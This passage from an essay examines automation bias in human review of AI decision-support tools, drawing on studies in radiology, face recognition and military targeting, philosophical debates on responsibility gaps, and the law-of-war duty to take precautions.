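Algorithms have improved greatly since 2015, but the false matches that remain may be harder for people to catch. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* explains that when an algorithm wrongly matches two people, they probably look alike to a person as well, whereas a missed match often has a cause that a person can easily see, such as a mask, an injury or a bad photograph. Testers often set algorithms to produce one false match in a million comparisons. At that rate, a search of ten million photographs would return about ten wrong people, all of whom might closely resemble the person sought.

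Knowing the algorithm's result also changes how people compare faces. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* summarises experiments by Fysh and Bindemann, in which people were more accurate when the algorithm was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard and colleagues found that people rated two faces as more similar if the algorithm had matched them. The detective who compares the still with the photograph is therefore not checking the match independently, as he could have done with the employer's time sheets.

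Evidence on military decisions is thinner. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with a national-security setting. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, a tendency that levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, so the experiment is better evidence of how trust varies with knowledge than of how often an officer would approve a bad target.

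*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the general public with people at the United States Military Academy and reports that the military group was less prone to automation bias. This is the best direct evidence that the officer's training might protect her from that bias. But the paper also notes that senior commanders' decisions about adopting AI can cause harm, and it leaves the study of teams to future research. The officer works in a team, with a superior who may expect her to approve.

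### When review adds errors

The effect of review depends on the same three rates as the refusal rate: the machine's error rate *e*, the share *c* of errors that the reviewer catches, and the share of correct outputs that she wrongly reverses, here called *r*. After review, the error rate is

*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *r*.

Review lowers the error rate only if the reviewer removes more errors than she adds, which means that *e* × *c* must be greater than (1 − *e*) × *r*. Rearranging gives the condition

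*e* > *r* / (*c* + *r*).

The table applies this to 1,000 cases.

| Machine's error rate (*e*) | Errors caught (*c*) | Correct outputs reversed (*r*) | Errors before review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 5% | 100 | 115 |
| 10% | 60% | 2% | 100 | 58 |
| 2% | 60% | 2% | 20 | about 28 |

Suppose a machine makes 100 errors in 1,000 outputs. A reviewer who catches 30% of the errors but wrongly reverses 5% of the correct outputs removes 30 errors and adds 45. At those rates, her review reduces errors only if the machine is wrong more than about 14% of the time. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors and reverses only 2% of the correct outputs cuts the total from 100 to 58. But if the machine improves until it is wrong only 2% of the time, and this second reviewer's rates stay the same, she adds more errors than she removes.

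We can apply the formula to the radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Inexperienced readers gave the wrong score to about 20% of scans when the suggestion was correct, and to about 80% when it was wrong. At the experiment's 30% error rate, the suggestions would contain 300 errors in 1,000 cases, and review by these readers would raise the total to about 383. Review by very experienced readers would lower it slightly, to about 287. These figures use a strict standard, because any departure from the exact BI-RADS score counts as an error, even if it would not change the patient's treatment.

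The formula also treats all errors as equally bad, which makes little sense for strikes. Suppose the 1,000 outputs are proposed strikes, and 100 of them would hit houses with no military value. An officer who catches 30% of errors and reverses 5% of correct outputs stops 30 wrongful strikes and 45 lawful ones. Her review raises the number of errors from 100 to 115, but it does more good than harm if a wrongful strike is more than 1.5 times (45 ÷ 30) as bad as the loss of a lawful target. In general, if a wrongful strike is *K* times as bad, review helps when *K* × *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *r*.

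Most people would put *K* well above 1.5, even allowing for those who might later be killed because an enemy command post survived. A mediocre review is therefore better than none, but that doesn't make the arrangement acceptable, because 70 wrongful strikes still go ahead. If *K* is above 9, refusing all 1,000 proposals would be better than approving them all, which is a reason not to use this software to choose targets.

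In screening, the more harmful error is usually a missed tumour, and such errors are rare. Suppose the software wrongly clears one patient in every thousand, and the radiologist recalls 2% of the healthy patients it clears. If she finds 71% of the missed tumours, as Chen's readers did unaided, she recalls about 28 healthy people for each tumour she finds. If she finds 39%, as they did with the tool, she recalls about 51. Many patients would accept either figure, but automation bias has nearly doubled the number of healthy people recalled for each tumour found.

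### When people and machines do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared performance using Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by how widely the results are spread. On average, people with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but slightly worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). In more than 95% of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

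The relevant comparison depends on what the institution could do instead. If the law requires a doctor to decide, the first result is a good reason to give her the software. But if a hospital says the doctor makes the software safer, it needs to compare the pair with the software alone, and the average result of that comparison is discouraging. The experiments also measured only performance, though there are other reasons to involve a person.

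When people were better than the AI, the combination on average beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment, AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. On photographs of birds, the AI was also 73% accurate, but people alone reached 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. Their experiments predate today's models, but if AI now outperforms people at more tasks, these results give reason to expect that human review will make decisions worse more often.

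Sánchez recounts a trial of open-ended diagnosis with similarly disappointing results. Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases, with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a later trial by the same researchers in which GPT-4 did help doctors with decisions about patient care, although they took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors also diagnosed better with AI, but doctors and AI together were again not clearly better than the AI alone.

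The strongest evidence for combining people and AI comes from breast screening in Sweden. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or AI-supported screening. The software sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two. According to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, it also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists. Sánchez reports that AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and that radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI support.

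*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's final results in January 2026. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round or within two years, occurred at a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference may be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, the limit its designers had set. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

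This result is consistent with Chen's experiment. Some women in the AI-supported group probably had tumours that the software rated low-risk and a radiologist then overlooked. But the programme as a whole missed no more cancers than before, and probably fewer, because the software found other cancers and directed more attention to the riskiest scans. The trial covered one country and one AI system, and did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

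*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. A scan with a high enough AI risk score went to a joint discussion even if both radiologists had passed it. This method did better than conventional reading. Because the radiologists did not know which scans the software had passed, they could not become less attentive to those scans.

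### What happens to the reviewer's own skill

Reviewers may get worse at catching errors after using the software for a long time. Researchers studied this at four colonoscopy centres in Poland, where doctors had begun using AI that points out adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In one randomised trial that Sánchez describes, using such tools raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

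The Polish researchers looked at what the same doctors did without the tool. Scimex reports that 19 endoscopists, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, did 795 procedures without AI before the centres introduced it and 648 without AI afterwards. The share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. It fell at every centre, though by very different amounts, according to The Hospitalist.

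The doctors may have stopped searching as carefully, but the study cannot establish that. It compared two three-month periods, and Sánchez notes that the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. The study also cannot show whether any loss of skill lasts. A common argument for human review is that the doctor will step in when the machine fails. If the effect is real, that argument is weaker, because the doctor would have less practice than those who worked before the machine arrived.

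### Which remedies work

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which reviewers over-relied on the machine less when they decided before seeing its answer, or when other "cognitive forcing" measures made them stop and think. Deciding first is not enough by itself. All of Chanda's doctors did so, and they still gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when they thought a source supported the model's wrong one. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. To decide first, the officer would have to look at the footage before she learned that the software had labelled the house a command post, and four minutes may not be long enough.

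Warnings can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June 2026, describes a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. The researchers had planted errors in three of its suggestions. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a red, amber or green light for each suggestion. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The light is also machine advice, based on ratings from three other language models. If all four models make the same mistake, the light will be green for a wrong suggestion. The researchers tested the two cues only together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

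Explanations are a commonly proposed safeguard with a poor record. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference across their 106 experiments. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI made clinicians less accurate, even when pictures showed what had influenced the AI. According to *Trusting the Tool*, however, explanations do reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than working it out alone. An arrow pointing to a shadow on a scan may meet that condition, but a paragraph on why a house is probably a command post meets it only if it leads the officer to footage or intercepts that she can quickly check.

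The evidence on training is mixed. The doctors in Pakistan had all taken a course on AI and still followed bad advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the damage. Specialist facial examiners did much better than passport officers, even though the officers had plenty of practice, possibly because officers seldom find out that they have missed a fraud and so can't learn from the mistake. Training on many cases with known answers seems more promising than a general warning about automation bias.

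Planted errors could supply such cases during ordinary work. Airports already insert pictures of weapons into baggage scans for this purpose. The trials described here use planted errors to measure reviewers' performance, not to test whether regular exposure makes them more alert. There is some reason to expect it would, because people tend to overlook things they rarely encounter, and a reviewer who saw the software fail last week has less reason to assume it will work today.

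Researchers have less directly tested smaller caseloads, which seem an obvious remedy. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts gave up correct judgements roughly 7% of the time with or without time pressure, though their estimates were further from the truth under pressure. Extra time alone may therefore not stop people from following bad advice. The MASAI trial cut the number of readings by 44% without detecting fewer cancers, but the software also changed which scans got a second reader, so the trial cannot separate the effect of that change from the effect of fewer readings.

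How much weight these remedies deserve depends partly on who took part in the experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online volunteers, who had little reason to care about tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Experts doing realistic work showed much weaker bias or none. A remedy that makes an indifferent volunteer concentrate may do little for a radiologist who is already trying to spot a faint tumour on a scan the software has marked as clear.

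## Is anyone to blame when the person in charge could not have known?

Some errors would get past any reviewer. Suppose the officer had spent an hour on the file instead of four minutes, and all the intercepts and footage had pointed to a command post. She would have approved the strike, as any careful officer would, and the family would still have died. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether anyone is to blame in such a case, and whether it matters if nobody is.

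### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts with ordinary machines, whose operating manuals describe what they will do and so pass control from the maker to the user. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, because everybody knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because no user expects that.

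Matthias thinks learning machines break this arrangement:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently.
2. A machine that keeps learning while it works will do things that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted.
3. So neither of them controls those actions, and holding either responsible would be unfair.
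4. People will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

One of his examples is a lift system that learns the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The maker may be able to prove that the system will eventually keep waiting times to a minimum, but could not have predicted this wait.

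Matthias argues that having an expert check each result and take responsibility for it would not work for software that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without a senior pathologist. If every machine could have an expert beside it, he says, nobody would need the machine. He adds that nobody can supervise a machine that has better information than they do or works too fast for them. Hospitals and armies have since put people beside their machines anyway, often where the machine is meant to save time rather than replace a missing expert. But if a radiologist does not have time to check a result, her presence does not overcome Matthias's objection.

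His claim about learning fits today's systems less well. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, point out that today's decision systems apply what they learned in earlier training. If a system no longer changes, its buyer can measure how often it goes wrong, at least on cases like those in the test, but still can't predict which case it will get wrong.

### Sparrow's case against autonomous weapons

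In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) uses this worry to argue against using certain weapons at all. His first premise is that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, especially those of civilians. He says that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why they died. He then imagines an aircraft, run by an advanced AI, that knowingly bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. He asks whom we should put on trial for the bombing.

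The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, whoever deploys it takes on that risk. If the weapon really makes its own choices, Sparrow thinks blaming its programmers is like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

The commander seems a better candidate for blame, since an officer who fires long-range artillery is held responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable. He rejects it for a weapon that chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders then influence but do not determine what the weapon does.

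The remaining candidate for blame is the machine, but we could hold it responsible only if we could punish it. Sparrow argues that punishment requires a capacity to suffer, and that the suffering would have to be real enough for us to feel we had wronged the machine if it turned out to be innocent. No weapon in existence or in development came close to having that capacity. He concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

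Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too immature to be held responsible for what they do. I think the comparison counts against his argument, because most people would blame the adults who armed the children for the killings that followed, and would blame them even more because the children cannot be held responsible.

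His argument also covers fewer cases than its conclusion suggests. He accepts that an officer who uses an unpredictable weapon without this stronger kind of independence remains responsible, as with artillery. But he adds that a version of the problem arises even when a human makes the final decision, as when a fighter pilot relies on a computer that marks other aircraft as friend or foe. If the computer marks an aircraft wrongly, it is unclear whether we can still hold the pilot responsible, and the officer with her list of targets is in the same position.

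### Who chose to run the risk?

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts those who have replied into people who doubt the gap exists, people who think it exists but aren't very concerned, and people who think it exists and worry about it.

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, disputes the claim that commanders lack control. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if it would happen in all relevantly similar situations if she gave an order, and would not happen if she did not. She therefore doesn't control whether an autonomous weapon hits a particular house, because in similar situations it might hit another target or none. But she does control whether the weapon is deployed, and so whether anyone faces the risk.

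Himmelreich compares her to a killer who starts a machine that picks one of two victims at random. The killer does not control which victim dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. Since the killer also has bad intentions, Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain rescue chief who sends rangers on a dangerous attempt to save an injured climber. The climber and a ranger die. The chief meant well and may deserve no blame, but he must explain why he took the risk, and perhaps apologise.

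Himmelreich argues that a commander can foresee mistakes, as anyone can, and that armies test their weapons to learn how often they fail. Some arithmetic strengthens his point. Suppose a weapon picks a wrong target once in every hundred attacks, and each error is independent of the others. An officer who orders one attack runs a 1% risk of hitting a wrong target. A general who approves 300 attacks should expect about three such errors, and has only about a 5% chance of none. Neither can know which attack will go wrong, but the general could have known that at least one almost certainly would. Ignorance is therefore a weaker excuse higher up the chain of command.

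Matthias anticipated this reply in a footnote. He says statistics about how well a machine usually performs do not rule out errors, and so do not help settle who is responsible. This misses Himmelreich's point. People can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing how it will turn out, which is why we blame drunk drivers.

Himmelreich's objection succeeds, but it shows only that someone must usually answer for the risk. That person is to blame only if the risk was unjustified, and sometimes it will have been justified. His definition also excludes some reviewers. If headquarters passes the decision to someone else whenever an officer refuses, the officer does not control even the risk, and whoever could have stopped the whole arrangement is responsible for that risk.

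Two other doubters rely less on control. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a gap, because he thinks our practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with new machines. But Matthias was asking whether blame would be fair, and flexible practices can also lead us to blame someone who doesn't deserve it. Kiener (2025) thinks the real problem is an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for the same harm. This fits most real cases better than a gap does, since somebody usually chose the software, set the pace or ignored a warning, but it fits less well when all of them took reasonable care.

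### Different gaps, and gaps worth having

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that there are four responsibility gaps, and that machine learning is only one of the causes. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame. In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their own part in what happened, as when the officer can't tell relatives why the software chose the family's house. In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from officials. An active responsibility gap arises beforehand, when people do not recognise or cannot carry out their duty to prevent harm.

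Matthias's argument concerns only blame, so this division does not refute it. Much can be done even if he is right, though none of it would make anyone blameworthy who wasn't already. Better records would let the officer explain her decision, and an independent inquiry could make the defence ministry explain its own. Training and time might have prevented the strike.

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), John Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome, and that one advantage of autonomous machines is that they let us accept them. A tragic choice is one in which every option involves a serious wrong or loss. Suppose two patients need the last intensive-care bed and have equal claims to it. A doctor who has to choose may feel guilty for years, and letting a machine choose could spare her that guilt without reducing either patient's chances.

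This seems right for choices where no answer is better than the others. The officer's choice was different because there was a correct answer about who was in the house. A gap there would protect people who might have found that answer and give them less reason to look for it next time. Even in the hospital, someone would have to explain why the machine was choosing.

Another reply is that responsibility does not require control. A senior officer could agree in advance to answer for whatever a weapon does, whether or not she is at fault. This might seem to meet Sparrow's requirement that someone "accept responsibility, or be capable of being held responsible". People can reasonably agree to explain, apologise, resign or pay compensation for harm that was not their fault. But such an agreement cannot justify punishment, because it does not make the person guilty, and war crimes generally require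 criminal intent. Superiors might also assign the responsibility to someone junior who has not agreed to it.

### When blame lands on the nearest person

Matthias and Sparrow worry that nobody will be fairly to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that people will still blame an operator who had little control. By absorbing the blame, the operator protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

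One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the aircraft. It then stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but one of the junior pilots raised it. The controls gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing. The stall warning also stopped when the nose was so high that the computer rejected the reading. It started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, even though that was the right thing to do.

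News reports in the United States focused on the pilots' errors. Airbus already knew that ice could block the sensors and had begun replacing them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. Elish argues that the way regulators certify autopilots also helps explain why pilots get the blame. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

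The same could happen with decision-support software. If a hospital approves its software on the understanding that a radiologist checks every scan, each tumour the software misses officially counts as the radiologist's mistake.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a software error caused a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, to give patients massive overdoses, and people blamed the manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because the accidents became public only after months of investigation, and because the technicians could not tell that anything was wrong except from patients' complaints of pain. An operator is more likely to become a crumple zone, taking the blame for the system's failure, when an accident gets immediate public attention and the operator could see some sign of trouble.

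Elish relies on a few famous accidents and their press coverage, so her evidence shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is. Some of the operators in her examples were also at fault. The Air France pilots, for instance, should have known how to recover from a stall. She objects that people treated the pilots' mistake as the whole explanation.

### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman crossing a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. Behind the wheel was a safety driver whose job was to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. Video from inside the car showed the driver looking down until moments before the crash.

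Eight days after the crash, a newspaper reported the local police chief's early view that Uber was probably not at fault. He did not rule out charges against the driver. Two months later, the National Transportation Safety Board wrote in a preliminary report that Uber's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian as a person and that its automatic braking was off. The car was a Volvo with its own safety features, but these did not work while Uber's software was driving. According to Elish, the Volvo's system would otherwise have been expected to stop the car in time. Prosecutors eventually charged the driver but not the company.

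The driver is a doubtful example of someone who could not have known, because she had a view of the road and a brake pedal. She was reportedly streaming a television programme, and if so, she neglected the one thing Uber employed her to do. In that respect she would resemble the detective, who could have checked the alibi but didn't.

But Uber could also have known better. It relied on a person to stay alert while the car mostly drove itself, though decades of research on pilots had shown that awareness tends to decline as automation increases. Google had already redirected its own self-driving programme because it could not find a reasonable solution to this "handoff problem". Uber also ran the car without the Volvo's braking system, which left an inattentive human as the last protection. The decision not to prosecute doesn't show that Uber took reasonable care, because a criminal conviction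 requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and, in most cases, more than ordinary carelessness.

The crash therefore supports both worries, which can both be true, as in the *John S. McCain* collision. The driver may have deserved blame, but people blamed her too much if they treated her inattention as the only cause. They also blamed the company too little if its choices made that inattention both likely and deadly.

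### Many hands and accountability sinks

Large organisations make it hard to find the people who should share the blame. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed "the problem of many hands" in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability for computer systems. The others were software bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software without accepting liability for it. She used the Therac-25 as an example because so many programmers and executives had contributed to it that each person's responsibility was hard to see.

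In the officer's case, one team decided that phone traffic was good evidence of a command post, and another tested the software in a city where people rarely share phones. A colonel set the four-minute limit, and a budget office cut the number of drone flights. Each may have assumed someone else would catch the errors.

The problem of many hands needs a different response from a responsibility gap, though the two can look alike. Better records and a thorough investigation will help when several people were careless and nobody can tell who did what, but even a perfect investigation will find no one to blame if everybody took reasonable care. An organisation that keeps poor records has an interest in presenting the first case as the second.

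Such an organisation may find it more convenient to have what the writer Dan Davies calls an "accountability sink", a rule book, procedure or computer system that lets a decision go out without anybody being responsible for it. If the arrested man complains, the desk sergeant may tell him that the computer picked him out, and the face-search unit may say that its results are only leads. The detective may point to the force's procedure, and the chief who approved it may say that detectives make their own decisions. Every answer may be true, but the man never reaches anyone who could change what happened to him. Davies stresses that sinks also block feedback, so the chief may never learn that innocent people are being jailed under the procedure.

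A human reviewer can become part of such a sink. Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing", by analogy with "greenwashing", for mentioning a human in the loop mainly to make a system look good. They also see a legal incentive to include a human, because the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, much as Article 22 of the GDPR does. They quote the researcher Ben Green, who writes that policies requiring human oversight "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms".

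Wilson and colleagues do not measure how often organisations do this, and an organisation may appoint a useless reviewer out of optimism rather than cynicism. Whatever the motive, their suggested test is what effect the human is supposed to have and whether there is any evidence of it. A hospital that has never checked whether its radiologists catch the software's errors cannot honestly present their signatures as a safeguard.

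The officer with four minutes is in the same position as the safety driver, but has less opportunity to do her job well. Her name is on the approval, so she is the easiest person to blame. The colonel's time limit and the budget office's cuts are recorded in other files, but the people who made those decisions could have known that the list would contain mistakes. Matthias now puts more emphasis on powerful institutions. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), he said that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". If they are ignoring rules, somebody is at fault after all. If the investigation of the strike stops at the officer who signed the approval, the next officer will have the same time limit.

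## How much care does the law of war require before an AI-assisted attack?

Whether an officer breaks the law of war by bombing a building depends largely on what she did to find out who was inside. A mistaken strike on a house full of civilians can therefore be lawful, and a strike on a real command post can be unlawful if she was only guessing. When an AI system nominates the target, what she has to check changes, but her duties stay the same because the law places them on the people who plan and decide attacks.

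### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The officer must apply three rules. Distinction allows her to attack only fighters and military objectives, such as a command post. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a military objective, if the civilian harm she should expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule on precautions requires her to take practical steps to get both judgments right.

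Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, lists the steps. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, goes through them one by one. Attackers must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective;
- choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it;
- refrain from an attack if they should expect it to cause excessive civilian harm;
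- cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive;
- warn civilians beforehand, unless circumstances do not permit it;
- choose the target that endangers civilians least, where several offer a similar advantage.

The United States has not ratified the Protocol. According to Miller's *Command Responsibility* (2021), the country still supports many of its provisions, either as customary law or because they match long-standing American practice.

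The duty to verify matters most for the officer, and it continues after somebody puts a house on a target list. Quéguiner notes that if time passes between the planning and the attack, the attackers must update their information in case the target has changed. The commanders had left a week before the strike, so a nomination based on older phone traffic needed to be checked again.

Phone data caused the same problem long before today's software. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American forces tracked satellite phones to find Iraqi leaders, and critics objected that a phone might have changed hands before the bombs fell. The United States reportedly admitted attacking senior figures without being sure who they were, based on evidence that some leader was probably in the building. Quéguiner finds this hard to reconcile with the principle of distinction and considers bombing on mere suspicion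 a violation in itself.

He does not expect the officer to have seen the house herself. Nearly everyone who approves an attack relies on intelligence staff, who are accountable for unreliable information. The officer is accountable if she has reliable information and still decides wrongly through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. Where software does part of the staff's work, the people who tested and adopted it have to be accountable for any unreliable information it produces.

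### What counts as feasible

When Britain signed the Protocol, it read "feasible" as whatever was practicable given all the circumstances, including those relevant to the success of military operations. This seemed to let armies put their own interests ahead of civilian lives. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it changed its declaration so that humanitarian considerations counted as well as military ones. Other states adopted that reading, and a treaty on landmines later included it. The current American definition is almost the same.

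Which precautions are feasible depends on the means an army has. Quéguiner says the Protocol does not require anyone to own sophisticated surveillance equipment, but does require them to systematically use the most effective means reasonably available. A militia with binoculars therefore has to check less than an army with drones overhead, and anyone who buys better sensors has to meet a higher standard.

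The duty to take feasible precautions can also count in favour of using AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reports the argument that decision-support systems help armed forces comply with the law by analysing more information more quickly. If a well-tested tool finds clinics and shelters that tired staff overlook, not using it could itself be a failure to take a feasible precaution.

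Lack of time is the hardest part of feasibility to judge, because an army may have caused it. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), by the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch, argues that deliberately shortening the time for verification cannot excuse a failure to take precautions. Under the Pentagon's legal manual, however, commanders may act "at the speed of relevance" on a good-faith assessment of the information they have.

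These positions conflict less than they seem to. If a rocket launcher will fire and drive away in three minutes, the officer must decide within that time. Quéguiner accepts that such a target allows only a quick analysis against criteria fixed in advance, though there must still be room for practical precautions. But a house stays where it is, so if the officer has only four minutes to check one because headquarters wants fifteen approvals an hour, the limit comes from headquarters and not the enemy. In that case Human Rights Watch has the better reading, because otherwise any army could avoid its duties under Article 57 by shortening its own deadlines.

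Headquarters may have a better reason to hurry, such as an enemy column that those command posts are directing towards its troops. That would justify checking the most urgent targets quickly, but not approving every nomination that the staff had no time to check.

### Doubt, and the American reading

Under the Protocol, anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Attackers must likewise presume that a building normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or school, is not serving the enemy. They must therefore treat the officer's house as a civilian home unless the evidence shows otherwise.

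The United States rejected this presumption for years, as *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024) recounts. In the 2015 edition of its manual, the Pentagon denied that the presumption existed in customary law, arguing that it might demand more certainty than war allows and might encourage defenders to mix with civilians. The Pentagon reversed its position in July 2023 after criticism from lawyers and members of Congress. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

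Under the revised manual, officers may still attack "even if they have some doubt", provided that they act in good faith and take feasible precautions. Good faith means an honest belief that the target is military. Speculation is not enough, so an officer may not treat a man as a fighter merely because he is of military age. But the manual sets no fixed standard of proof. What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the danger to civilians if the officer is wrong, the danger to the officer's own side, and the expected military advantage.

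Some critics think the revision did too little because the manual still requires "feasible precautions" where the Protocol requires "all feasible precautions", and they fear that omitting "all" lowers the standard. Others think the revision went too far. *2023 DOD Manual Revision*, a commentary from the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre on the law of war, objects that the Pentagon turned a practice into a legal duty when the Army's field manual had called it "more restrictive" than the law requires.

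The Protocol cannot forbid every attack that carries some doubt, because hardly any would then be lawful. Quéguiner himself quotes the Israeli jurist Yoram Dinstein, who says that nobody can guarantee absolute certainty about a target. The more important difference is over whether a target's value can make up for weak evidence. Under the judges' approach in the *Galić* case, attackers first ascertain that a target is military, and only then weigh its value against the expected civilian harm. The American manual treats expected advantage as one factor in how much evidence is reasonable. An American officer might therefore accept weaker evidence that a house is an army headquarters than that it is an ammunition store, even if the same family were inside.

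### The reasonable commander

Lawyers judge these decisions by asking what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. An early source of this standard is the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark in 1944. He expected Soviet troops to pursue him, but they did not. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because it judged the danger as it had appeared to him.

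Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb forces that shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo from 1992 to 1994. In *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) convicted him and set out the proportionality test that lawyers still cite. Under that test, an attack is disproportionate if a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, who used the available information sensibly, could have foreseen too many civilian casualties. The judges also held that nobody may attack a person without reasonably believing that the person is a combatant.

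The judges considered what the attackers could have expected rather than the results. The tribunal's summary, *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), describes one shelling in which half of the victims were soldiers. The judges still found it disproportionate because the attackers could clearly have expected too many civilian casualties when they planned it. The judges also cited Germany's declaration that a decision must not be judged with hindsight. So if the officer learns on Friday that the commanders had gone, that does not make Thursday's approval unreasonable.

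*The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* describes the standard as relatively subjective and says it leaves commanders a significant margin of appreciation, meaning room to differ without breaking the law. Two sensible officers could read the same intercepts differently. A stated error rate may narrow that room, because both officers and any later investigator would have to account for the same figure.

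*Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) describes the test as covering information "actually or reasonably available", which can include information she never looked at. Miller says that commanders must seek out what is reasonably available. They may not rely on assurances from superiors or subordinates that they should have known were unreliable. It would be odd if they could rely more freely on software.

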